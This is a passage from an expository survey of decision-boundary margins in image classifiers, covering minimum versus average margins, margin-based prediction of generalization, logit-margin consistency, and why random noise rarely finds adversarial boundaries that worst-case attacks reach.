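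A theorem by Soudry and colleagues predicts the rise in the minimum margin. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary of a support vector machine, the linear classifier with the largest possible minimum margin. The theorem doesn't cover the average margin, but a small example shows why the average can fall while the minimum rises.

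Suppose one class has nine images at (2, 0) and one at (0, 1.5), the other class has their mirror images at (−2, 0) and (0, −1.5), and the boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the weights start at zero, the first training step counts all images equally, so the weights then point along the mean of the first class, (1.8, 0.15). This direction gives the largest possible average margin, 1.81, but the image at (0, 1.5) is only 0.12 from the boundary. That image now has the largest loss, so further training turns the weights towards it until they point along (0.6, 0.8). Every image then has a margin of 1.2, so the minimum margin has risen almost tenfold while the average has dropped by a third.

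This resembles the jump and decline in deep networks, but the argument doesn't carry over directly, because deep networks start from random weights and have curved boundaries. Wu and Yu therefore repeated the measurement on logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They divided each logit difference by the steepest gradient they found at about 51,000 random points around the image, which approximates a lower bound on the margin. The average fell and the minimum rose in every case except the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. DeepFool overestimates margins and this method is designed to underestimate them, so their agreement on the decline is good evidence that it is real. Wu and Yu don't claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, and they note that one can build symmetric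 toy datasets without it.

### What the minimum and the average leave out

The minimum margin over a dataset depends on a single image, often an unusual one. If a network correctly classifies two images of different classes, its boundary must cross the straight line between them, so at least one of them has a margin of no more than half their distance. The closest pair of training images with different labels therefore limits the minimum for every network that fits the data, however far the boundary is from all other images. If the dataset contains two copies of a photograph with different labels, no classifier can fit both. Adding images can lower the minimum but not raise it. Wu and Yu give misclassified images a negative margin, so under their definition the minimum is negative if the network misclassifies any image.

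Wu and Yu reasonably call the average margin a better indicator of robustness, but a few large values can dominate it. If nine images have margins of 0.1 and a tenth has a margin of 2, the average is 0.29, although perturbations of size 0.15 can change the labels of nine of the ten. To limit this effect, Wu and Yu cap each image's margin at a fixed value when they add a reward for large average margins to the training objective.

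The results for the convolutional network on MNIST also show why an average margin should be checked against the accuracy curve. Trained with the reward, the network had an estimated average margin of 1.40 and 97.3% accuracy under PGD at size 2. If 97.3% of the images had margins above 2, the average would be at least 1.95, so either the estimated average is too low or PGD missed many adversarial examples. A version trained only with a limit on how fast its output can change had nearly the same average margin, 1.34, but only 27.0% accuracy at size 2. The ordinary version had the lowest average margin, 1.01, but 87.5% accuracy, whereas LeNet with ordinary training had 22.6%. I would not trust any of the high accuracies without testing them with a stronger attack.

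### Do larger margins mean better generalization?

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. For support vector machines, statistical theory ties a larger margin to better generalization. In deep networks, the evidence above points the other way, since average margins shrink while test accuracy improves. Adversarial training enlarges margins but often lowers clean accuracy. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) also cites a training method by Elsayed and colleagues that measurably enlarged margins without significantly improving test accuracy.

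Margins measured inside the network have predicted generalization better. A hidden layer's margin is the distance its activations must move before the network's label changes. In 2019 Jiang, Krishnan, Mobahi and Bengio estimated these margins at three equally spaced layers, using a single step of the linear formula. They then fitted a linear regression that predicted the generalization gap of a set of networks from summaries of the margin distributions.

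Hidden margins need rescaling before we can compare them across networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the margins at that layer ten times as large. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each margin by the square root of the total variance of the layer's features, which grows by the same factor. Input margins don't have this problem, because all networks for a given task take the same images.

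Mouton and colleagues compared the two kinds of margin on the benchmark from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a 2020 competition. The benchmark contains 550 trained image classifiers in eight groups, called tasks. The networks in a task share a dataset and differ in settings such as depth. All have a training loss near zero, so ranking them by generalization gap is essentially the same as ranking by test accuracy. For each network, they computed the average margin of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, then compared the ranking by margin with the ranking by test accuracy.

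They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. The table also includes constrained margins, which the next part explains.

| Task | Network and dataset | Input margin | Hidden, first layer | Hidden, all layers | Constrained margin |
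|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | NIN, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | FCN, CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 5 | FCN, CINIC-10, without it | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 6 | NIN, Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 7 | NIN, Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 8 | VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
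| 9 | NIN, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| | Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

There is no task 3. VGG, NIN and FCN are types of convolutional network, and batch normalization rescales a layer's activations during training.

An average correlation of 0.24 means that input margins put about 62% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. These scores use margins estimated with a single linear step. With an iterative version of DeepFool, which should come closer to the boundary, the average correlation dropped to 0.09 and was negative on four of the eight tasks. The poor result therefore comes from the margin itself rather than from crude estimates of it.

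Hidden margins do much better on average, but the result depends heavily on the layer. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.51 for the first layer and 0.35 for the last, but on Fashion-MNIST the last layer did better than the first. Mouton and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which layer will work, so choosing the best layers after seeing the results overstates how predictive hidden margins are.

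### Constrained margins

According to Mouton and colleagues, input margins fail to predict generalization because the nearest boundary can lie in a direction in which test data don't vary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. Brightening them may be the shortest way to a wrong label, but the border pixels are black in the test images too, so this nearby boundary doesn't lower test accuracy.

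A classifier with a larger margin can be less robust to the variation that test images contain. Suppose two linear classifiers on two-pixel images both give an image F = 3, and the second pixel never varies in the data. The first classifier has gradient (1, 10), so its margin is 3/10.05, about 0.30. The second has gradient (5, 5), so its margin is 3/7.07, about 0.42. If only the first pixel can change, reaching the decision boundary takes a change of 3 for the first classifier and 0.6 for the second.

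Mouton and colleagues use principal component analysis to identify the relevant directions in real data. It finds the direction along which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The constrained margin is the margin within the subspace spanned by the first m directions. A linear step in calculating it is DeepFool's step from the previous section, with the gradient projected onto these directions.

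They repeat this as DeepFool does, with three changes. Each step covers only a quarter of the computed distance, so the search approaches the boundary gradually. After each step they clip the image to the permitted pixel range, which matters more here because constrained perturbations are much larger. The search ends when the distance changes by less than 0.01, when the image stops getting closer to a tie between the classes, or after 100 steps.

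The value of m comes from the bend in a plot of the variance that each component explains. This gives three to eight directions, out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The whole calculation takes one to two minutes per network on one graphics processor and doesn't use class labels to choose the directions.

Restricting the search raised the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.66, and a correlation of 0.66 is equivalent to ordering 83% of pairs correctly. Constrained margins also beat both versions of hidden margins in the table on six of the eight tasks. When Mouton and colleagues allowed more and more directions on tasks 1 and 4, the correlation fell to that of the ordinary input margin. When they used ten directions at a time, the first components gave the best predictions. Later groups did worse, and on task 1 their correlation became negative.

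The competition itself scored entries by conditional mutual information, which measures how much a quantity reveals about the generalization gap once some of the training settings are known. Higher is better. Entrants could develop their methods on tasks 1 to 5, and only tasks 6 to 9 counted towards the final score. Mouton and colleagues did no tuning on tasks 6 to 9. These are the averages over those four tasks:

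| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Constrained margins | 27.0 |
| Response of accuracy to growing perturbations of the training images (Schiff and colleagues) | 24.2 |
| Clustering of hidden features, combined with accuracy on blended images (Natekar and Sharma, the competition's winners) | 22.9 |
| Hidden margins on blended images (Natekar and Sharma) | 13.9 |
| Hidden margins on augmented images (Natekar and Sharma) | 9.3 |
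| Hidden margins with a cluster-based normalization (Chuang and colleagues) | 7.6 |
| Output margins with the same normalization (Chuang and colleagues) | 6.5 |

Mouton and colleagues list 23.6 for Schiff and colleagues, but that is the average over all eight tasks. Constrained margins score 28.2 over the same tasks and still lead, although they had the best score on four tasks and the worst of the seven measures on both CINIC-10 tasks. The comparison omits a method by Zhang and colleagues, which tests each network on synthetic images from a generative model. This method predicts generalization very well but doesn't link it to any property of the network.

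The main known weakness of constrained margin as a predictor is its sensitivity to depth. On task 1, constrained margin is clearly related to test accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differs between the groups, so the one found in either group is little help in predicting accuracy in the other. No single setting explains the weaker results on tasks 5 and 7. Mouton and colleagues observe that no network combined a large constrained margin with poor test accuracy, and suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help, even where it doesn't fully determine accuracy.

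In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) tested only small fully connected networks and convolutional networks of 2 to 12 layers, leaving out ResNets because of the computation involved. The thesis also reports that different kinds of noise in the training set affect margins very differently, so margins may not be comparable between networks trained on data of different quality.

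Researchers have also used hidden margins outside the benchmark. *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing* (2024) studied networks that detect whether someone has pasted part of one photograph into another. Among 138 detectors with at least 75% accuracy on their original data, those with the largest hidden margins on their training images were mostly the ones that performed best when later processing altered the photographs.

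### When the logit difference can stand in for the margin

Estimating an input margin takes many gradient computations, while the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, can be computed directly from the network's output. The logit margin falls to zero along the shortest path to the boundary, so its starting value equals the length of that path, which is the input margin, times the average rate at which it falls. If that rate is similar for all images, ranking them by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin.

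Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger input margin. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some logit-margin threshold separates the vulnerable images, whose input margin is at most ε, from the others. If a network is not margin-consistent, some image has a smaller input margin but a larger logit margin than another. For an ε between their input margins, only the first image is vulnerable, but any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

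Their explanation for why a network might satisfy the condition starts with its last layer, which is linear. In the space of that layer's inputs, the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is exactly the logit gap divided by the length of w_i − w_j, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. In the networks they examined, these lengths vary so little that the logit margin ranks images almost as well as the exact distance does. Consistency then follows if the earlier layers preserve distances, up to a common factor, along the directions that lead to the boundary. This is a hypothesis, though the distances between images and their adversarial examples in the last layer's input space correlate with both kinds of margin. Limiting how quickly the earlier layers change their output isn't enough, because it bounds the logit margin from above but doesn't ensure that it ranks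 images in the same order as the input margin.

Kendall's correlation between l-infinity margins and logit margins on the test images ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 of 19 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. For all 13 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. For five ImageNet networks, measured on 1,000 images, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.78.

With a correlation of 0.75, about one pair of images in eight is in the wrong order. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 meant wrongly flagging between 13% and 33% of the robust ones, depending on the network. The threshold has to be set separately for each network, since it ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 logits across networks.

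The two networks that fail are a WideResNet-28-4 from Ding and colleagues (2020), with a correlation of 0.28, and a WideResNet-28-10 from Xu and colleagues (2023), with 0.43. Flagging 95% of their vulnerable images also flags more than 80% of the robust ones. Xu's network has 63.9% robust accuracy, more than most of the others, so low robustness does not explain the failures. Both networks come from methods that try to enlarge input margins directly, which might move the boundary away from some images without raising their logit gaps to match. Two networks are too few to establish this, and a network trained with Ding's method for l2 perturbations reached a correlation of 0.66.

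For both networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the features that enter the last layer, using 5,000 training images with estimated margins. The correlation with the input margin rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for Ding's network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for Xu's. The last layer therefore discards some of the information that the features contain about the margin.

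Logit margins make it possible to estimate robust accuracy without attacking every test image. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random 500 test images, find the logit threshold that best reproduces robust accuracy on them, and apply it to all 10,000. On CIFAR-10, attacking 300 images was enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points for most networks, though not for the two inconsistent ones. Logit margins can also help pick out inputs for a full attack or formal verification while a system is running. However, they give no guarantee for any single image, and Ngnawé and colleagues did not test attacks designed to produce a large logit margin. The logit margin is also of little use for normally trained networks, where almost every image is vulnerable at the usual ε.

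Later work also uses logit margins. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues that ranks training images by logit margin to decide which ones to perturb in adversarial training. This saves computation because attacking each image takes most of it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether checking if an image keeps its label under perturbations such as random noise helps detect misclassified images. Across 84 trained convolutional networks and transformers, adding this check to the margin improved the detection score by only 0.003 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The images that changed label mostly had small margins, so ranking by margin had already marked them as doubtful. Neither result tests whether logit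 margins track the distance to the boundary, so the evidence for margin consistency still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

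## Random noise versus worst-case perturbations

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is usually much larger in a random direction than the margin. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network often changes its label after an invisible, well-chosen perturbation of l2 length 0.1, but usually keeps its label under random noise twenty times as long. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the boundary appears far away in most random two-dimensional slices through an image, even though it is very close in a few directions. A perfectly flat boundary is enough to produce this gap.

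### A random direction is almost parallel to the boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the image, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight from the image to the boundary. A step of length t along another unit vector v brings the image t(v·n) closer to the boundary, so the image reaches it when t = D/(v·n).

If v is a random unit vector, the squares of its components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. Since n can serve as one of these axes, the size of v·n is typically about 1/√d. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.018, so a random direction makes an angle of about 89 degrees with the shortest path to the boundary. The distance to the boundary along v is then about √d times the margin, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet crop.

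A margin of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 thus corresponds to a random perturbation of length about 5.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale.

The factor √d is only a typical size. In high dimensions v·n follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. If we can move either way along v, the median distance to the boundary is therefore about 1.5√d margins, and 90% of directions give a distance between 0.5√d and 16√d. A few directions are so nearly parallel to the boundary that the distance has no useful upper limit.

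### Searching within a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between random noise and a full attack. In their "semi-random" regime, an attacker looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace. The attacker can only move along a random line when m = 1, and can search the whole input space when m equals its dimension d.

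For a linear classifier, the ratio of the margin in a subspace to the full margin is the length of the gradient divided by the length of its projection onto that subspace. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector of the same length onto the first m coordinates. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the projection keeps about m/d of the squared length, and the ratio is about √(d/m).

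Because the required perturbation scales with the square root of d/m, an attacker restricted to a small random subspace can still succeed with a fairly small perturbation. If m = 0.01d, the perturbation needs to be only ten times the margin. For an ImageNet crop, using ten random dimensions reduces the factor from 388 to 123. The required perturbation also varies less in larger subspaces, because the projection averages over more coordinates. When m is at least 250, the squared ratio in the proof stays between 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m with high probability.

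Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on 1,000 images per network, drawing a new subspace for each image and estimating both distances with a method like DeepFool. They divided the measured ratio by √(d/m), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement with the law. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this value for LeNet and two larger ImageNet networks.

| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
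|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Chance alone explains the large spread for MNIST, because one hundredth of its 784 dimensions is about eight. With eight random dimensions, a perfectly flat boundary would give an average of about 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. For the two ImageNet networks, a flat boundary would give 1.00 ± 0.02, so the 4% excess is real but small.

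The two estimates agree, but both are probably too high because DeepFool tends to overestimate distances. If the overestimate is smaller inside a subspace than in the full space, the true ratio is larger than √(d/m). Nobody seems to have repeated the table's measurements with a stronger attack.

The law also seems to hold roughly for subspaces that are not random. Fawzi and colleagues built one from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at many positions and scales in an image. Its d/m was about 228, for which the law gives a factor of 15. The smallest label-changing perturbation they found in this subspace was a faint overlay of these words, and the perturbed image looked the same as the original.

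### How flat the boundary has to be

The law can fail when the boundary is curved, because the random path moves far sideways before it reaches the boundary. While covering the margin r towards the boundary, it also travels about √(d/m) × r sideways. At a sideways distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). The departure here is about r²d/(2mR), which is small compared with r only if r/R is much smaller than m/d.

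The condition that Fawzi and colleagues prove sufficient has the same form. They define the curvature κ through the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. They take this ball's radius at the point of the boundary where it is smallest, and κ is 1 divided by that radius. The law holds up to constant factors if

κ × r ≤ 0.2 m/(ζd),

where ζ is close to 1 when m is large. For m = d/100, the radius must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary, which is 50 for a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.1. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10 it must be more than 15,000 times the distance. When the condition is met, the distance in the subspace is, with high probability, between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) margins, again apart from factors that approach 1 as m grows.

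The condition applies to the boundary between two classes, F = 0, not to the whole decision boundary. With three classes and linear logits, for example, each pair has a flat boundary, but the three regions can meet in a corner, where no ball fits and κ is infinite. The corner doesn't affect the law, because the attacker needs to reach only the nearest other class. If the law holds for each pair, it holds for the smallest of the distances. Fawzi and colleagues also leave out classes whose boundaries are too far away to be the nearest one in the subspace. Otherwise, a class that never borders the image's class would have an infinite r and violate the condition.

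Measuring κ for the trained networks is hard in high dimensions, so they instead drew two-dimensional slices through the images, each spanned by the minimal perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries were nearly straight except at the corners. If the curvature in the slices were the true κ, the condition would hold for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. This is weak evidence because a slice along a random direction can miss a few strongly curved directions. Paiton and colleagues found less curvature in random subspaces than in those that an attack selects.

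### Attack success in random subspaces

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tests the law with success rates instead of distances. It confines PGD to a new random subspace for each image and counts how many images the attack makes the network misclassify at each ε. The networks are a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images.

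If subspace margins are √(d/m) times the full margins, an attack of l2 size ε in the subspace should succeed as often as an attack of size ε√(m/d) in the full space. With ε rescaled to ε√(m/d), the success curves for different m nearly coincided for all three networks.

In the linear case, an attacker who can change only m randomly chosen pixel values needs an l-infinity perturbation about d/m times as large as one with access to all d values, compared with √(d/m) times for the l2 norm. Changing each of the m values by up to ε can shift F by at most ε times the sum of their absolute weights, which is on average m/d of the full sum. With access to a tenth of the pixel values, the attacker therefore needs about 3.2 times the l2 size but ten times the l-infinity size. The measured curves also coincided under the l-infinity rescaling.

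The rule held less well for the l1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. The best l1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the most sensitive pixel value. A small random set of pixel values may not contain any very sensitive ones, so the size of the set can matter, although a formula based on averages would predict that it does not.

Godfrey and colleagues also had to adjust PGD's step size to the number of dimensions, because with some standard settings the perturbation never reached the permitted size ε. Stopping short of ε would have made the network look more robust to perturbations in small subspaces than it is.

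### Error rates in Gaussian noise

A flat boundary also makes it possible to calculate the margin from the effect of noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and count how often the label becomes wrong. Only the part of the noise along the boundary's normal matters, and this part is a single bell-shaped random number with standard deviation σ, whatever d is. The label changes when it exceeds the distance D, so the error rate is

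μ = Φ(−D/σ), or equivalently D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

If a network's error rate is 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. The noise has length σ√d. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary, but in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance. A network can therefore classify 99% of very noisy copies of an image correctly and still have a boundary very close to the original.

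Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the boundary only slowly. At the same σ, an error rate of one in a million puts the boundary 0.48 away, so cutting the errors by a factor of 10,000 just doubles the distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very heavy noise, with σ = 0.6, a margin of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

To test whether trained networks obey this relation, they searched for the σ that gives a 1% error rate at each test image and compared it with the distance to the nearest error found by PGD. They tested an ordinary, a noise-trained and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary and a noise-trained Inception v3 on ImageNet. Most of the plotted points were close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with distances larger than expected from the noise results.

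Several nearby rival classes could cause such a deviation, because each adds to the error rate without shortening the distance to the nearest boundary. With ten flat boundaries at the same distance in unrelated directions, a 1% error rate would correspond to a distance of 3.1σ, instead of 2.3σ for a single boundary.

Each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which hides the variation between images, and the search did not look beyond a distance of 1. Two images that Ford and colleagues examined closely show how far off the formula can be. For one CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of copies with noise at σ = 0.04 were classified as "frog". The formula puts the frog region 0.11 away, while PGD found it at 0.16. (They list a prediction of 0.081, which corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The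 formula gives a distance of 0.25, and PGD found 0.19. But when any wrong label was allowed, the attack reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the frequency of one wrong label in noise is a poor guide to the distance to another.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the errors are farthest from the noisy copies when the boundary is flat. In the example above, at least half of the noisy pictures would be within 0.23 of a misclassified one. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used PGD to measure their distances to the nearest error. All five networks were close to the limit, so these distances could not increase much unless the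 networks made fewer errors in noise. The theorem does not apply to the clean image, which could be farther from the errors than its noisy copies are.

### Noise measured in other norms

The factor √d relates two lengths measured in the l2 norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends this comparison to noise drawn uniformly from all perturbations up to a given size in another norm. In the l-infinity case, every pixel value changes by a random amount of at most η. The paper compares the l-infinity margin with the η at which a small fixed share of the noisy copies change label.

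In the linear case, a worst-case change of size η shifts F by η times the sum of the absolute weights. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they shift F by an amount proportional to η times the l2 length of the weights. The sum is between 1 and √d times the length, and about 0.8√d times the length for weights that point in a random direction. Other norms give a different constant in front of √d, except for the l1 norm, where the factor is √(2d ln d). Sparse noise, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, is therefore even less effective relative to its worst case.

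For nonlinear networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume only that two parallel planes enclose the boundary near its closest point to the image. If the planes are at 0.9 and 1.1 times the margin, the bounds for linear classifiers loosen by 10%. However, the planes have to enclose the boundary as far out as the noise reaches, which in the l2 case is about √d times the margin.

One study fitted a single unknown constant on a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. It then used the same constant, with worst-case distances computed by DeepFool, to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were accurate for every norm tested.

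The formula also explains why networks tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, which behaves much like l-infinity noise. For an ImageNet crop with an l-infinity margin of 0.1 steps on the 0–255 scale, the formula predicts that the network tolerates a rounding step of about 32, which leaves 8 levels, or 3 bits. Franceschi and colleagues checked such predictions on 8,000 images. Most of the images could be reduced to about 3 bits without a change of label, although they were visibly damaged.

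### Why sampling rarely finds the nearby boundary

These results suggest that testing a classifier with random noise can give a false sense of safety. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a number on it. If a flat boundary lies at distance D and the noise is a random perturbation of length up to δ, the probability of crossing is at most

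½ (1 − D²/δ²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10, this is about one in ten million when the noise is ten times the margin, and less than 10⁻²⁷ when it is five times the margin.

This result is compatible with the 1% error rates of Ford and colleagues because the two results describe different noise. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise as d grows, so its component along the boundary normal shrinks as 1/√d. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel, so the total length grows as √d and the component along the normal stays the same size. Noise crosses the boundary reasonably often only if σ is comparable to the margin, and in high dimensions such noise is very long.

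Sutton and colleagues then tried it on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a German traffic-sign dataset into two-class problems and trained a small convolutional network on each. For ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They attacked each image along its loss gradient, and added 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. The first column of numbers is the share of test images on which the attack fooled the network. The other columns are the share of those images on which at least one random perturbation also fooled it.

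| Dataset | Attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The networks are much less sensitive to noise than to the attack, but the formula for a flat boundary does not match the measured rates. On CIFAR-10, it predicts that 2,000 perturbations per image, each ten times the margin, would change the label of at most one image in 5,000, but the labels of 40% changed. This is probably because the attack follows a single gradient direction and so overestimates the margin. A flat boundary at 0.6 times the measured distance would give roughly the observed rate. On Fashion-MNIST, which has only 784 dimensions, the formula predicts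 a label change for nearly every image at ten times the margin, but only 57% changed. In those networks, either the boundary must bend away from many of the images or the noise must push in directions that affect the label less than a random direction would.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random noise does reveal the classifier's weakness. Suppose each class fills half of a ball, with the flat faces of the two halves touching at the boundary. In high dimensions, most of a half-ball's volume lies at a distance of about 1/√d of the radius from its flat face. A random perturbation as long as the radius also moves a point by about 1/√d of the radius along the normal. Because both quantities shrink together, about a quarter of such perturbations change the label however large d becomes. Noise fails to reach the boundary only if the margins do not shrink this way as d grows.

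### What training on noise does to the margin

The same calculation suggests that adding noise to the training images is an inefficient way to move the boundary farther from them. Weak noise almost never carries an image across the boundary, so it rarely exposes the misclassified points nearby. Noise strong enough to cross the boundary also hides the content of the image.

Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise helps somewhat against worst-case perturbations. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 on ImageNet, choosing a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. This increased both the noise level that the networks tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also increased both, but it increased the distance more, and the noise tolerance less, than training on noise did.

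Sutton and colleagues found a more negative result. They trained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks with noise of l2 length up to 3.2, 16 or 32, drawn either from a ball or independently for each pixel value. Even the large noise barely reduced the share of images on which the attack succeeded, and it lowered accuracy a lot. The two studies differ in network, attack and measure. Both results can be correct, because a network's boundaries can move somewhat farther from its images and still be within the attack's range for nearly all of them.

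The accuracy lost by training with noise depends on the images. Training Inception v3 with noise at σ up to 0.4 lowered its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs only from 75.9% to 74.2%. The CIFAR-10 network trained at that level classified 76.5% of images correctly after the mildest reduction in contrast, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary network. Large photographs contain many pixels that repeat the same information, so the same noise per pixel probably hides less of what is in them.

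A network that has memorised its noisy training images does not necessarily do well on new ones. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a WRN-28-10 at σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

Random noise is a useful check on defences because it needs no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, that had seemed to work because they made gradients vanish. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that moved a nearly flat boundary away from the images would have improved it.

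### Where the √d law fails

The law assumes that the noise is not aligned with the boundary in any particular way. Franceschi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for l-infinity noise when a linear classifier depends on only one pixel. The worst-case change to that pixel is the same size as a typical random change to it, so the factor is 1 instead of √d.

Gaussian noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. Noise that lies entirely along the boundary's normal is about as effective as an attack of the same length, while noise parallel to a flat boundary never changes the label. Franceschi and colleagues tested an intermediate case on VGG-19 by adding noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images. The tolerated noise was mostly between 0.5√d and 2√d times the margin, but it was larger for images with many white pixels. These pixels often belong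 to the background, so the location of the noise was related to which parts of the image the network uses.

Changes that occur in photography, such as loss of contrast, are not random directions either, so sampling noise around an image does not test for them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues tolerates more noise than an ordinary network, but under the most severe loss of contrast it was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

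The law can also fail because of the boundary's shape. If the boundary is a circle centred on the image, as in the first section, or a sphere in higher dimensions, the factor is 1. When a rival class occupies only a small ball, almost every random direction misses it.

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands large l-infinity perturbations but tolerates random noise less well than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network, and 27.5% compared with 81.4% when noise turned a fifth of the pixels black. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel value to black or white, which removes any change below a threshold. Beyond the threshold the output can change abruptly, so the boundary is not as flat as the formula requires, and a large l-infinity margin no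 longer implies a high tolerance for noise.

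## How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

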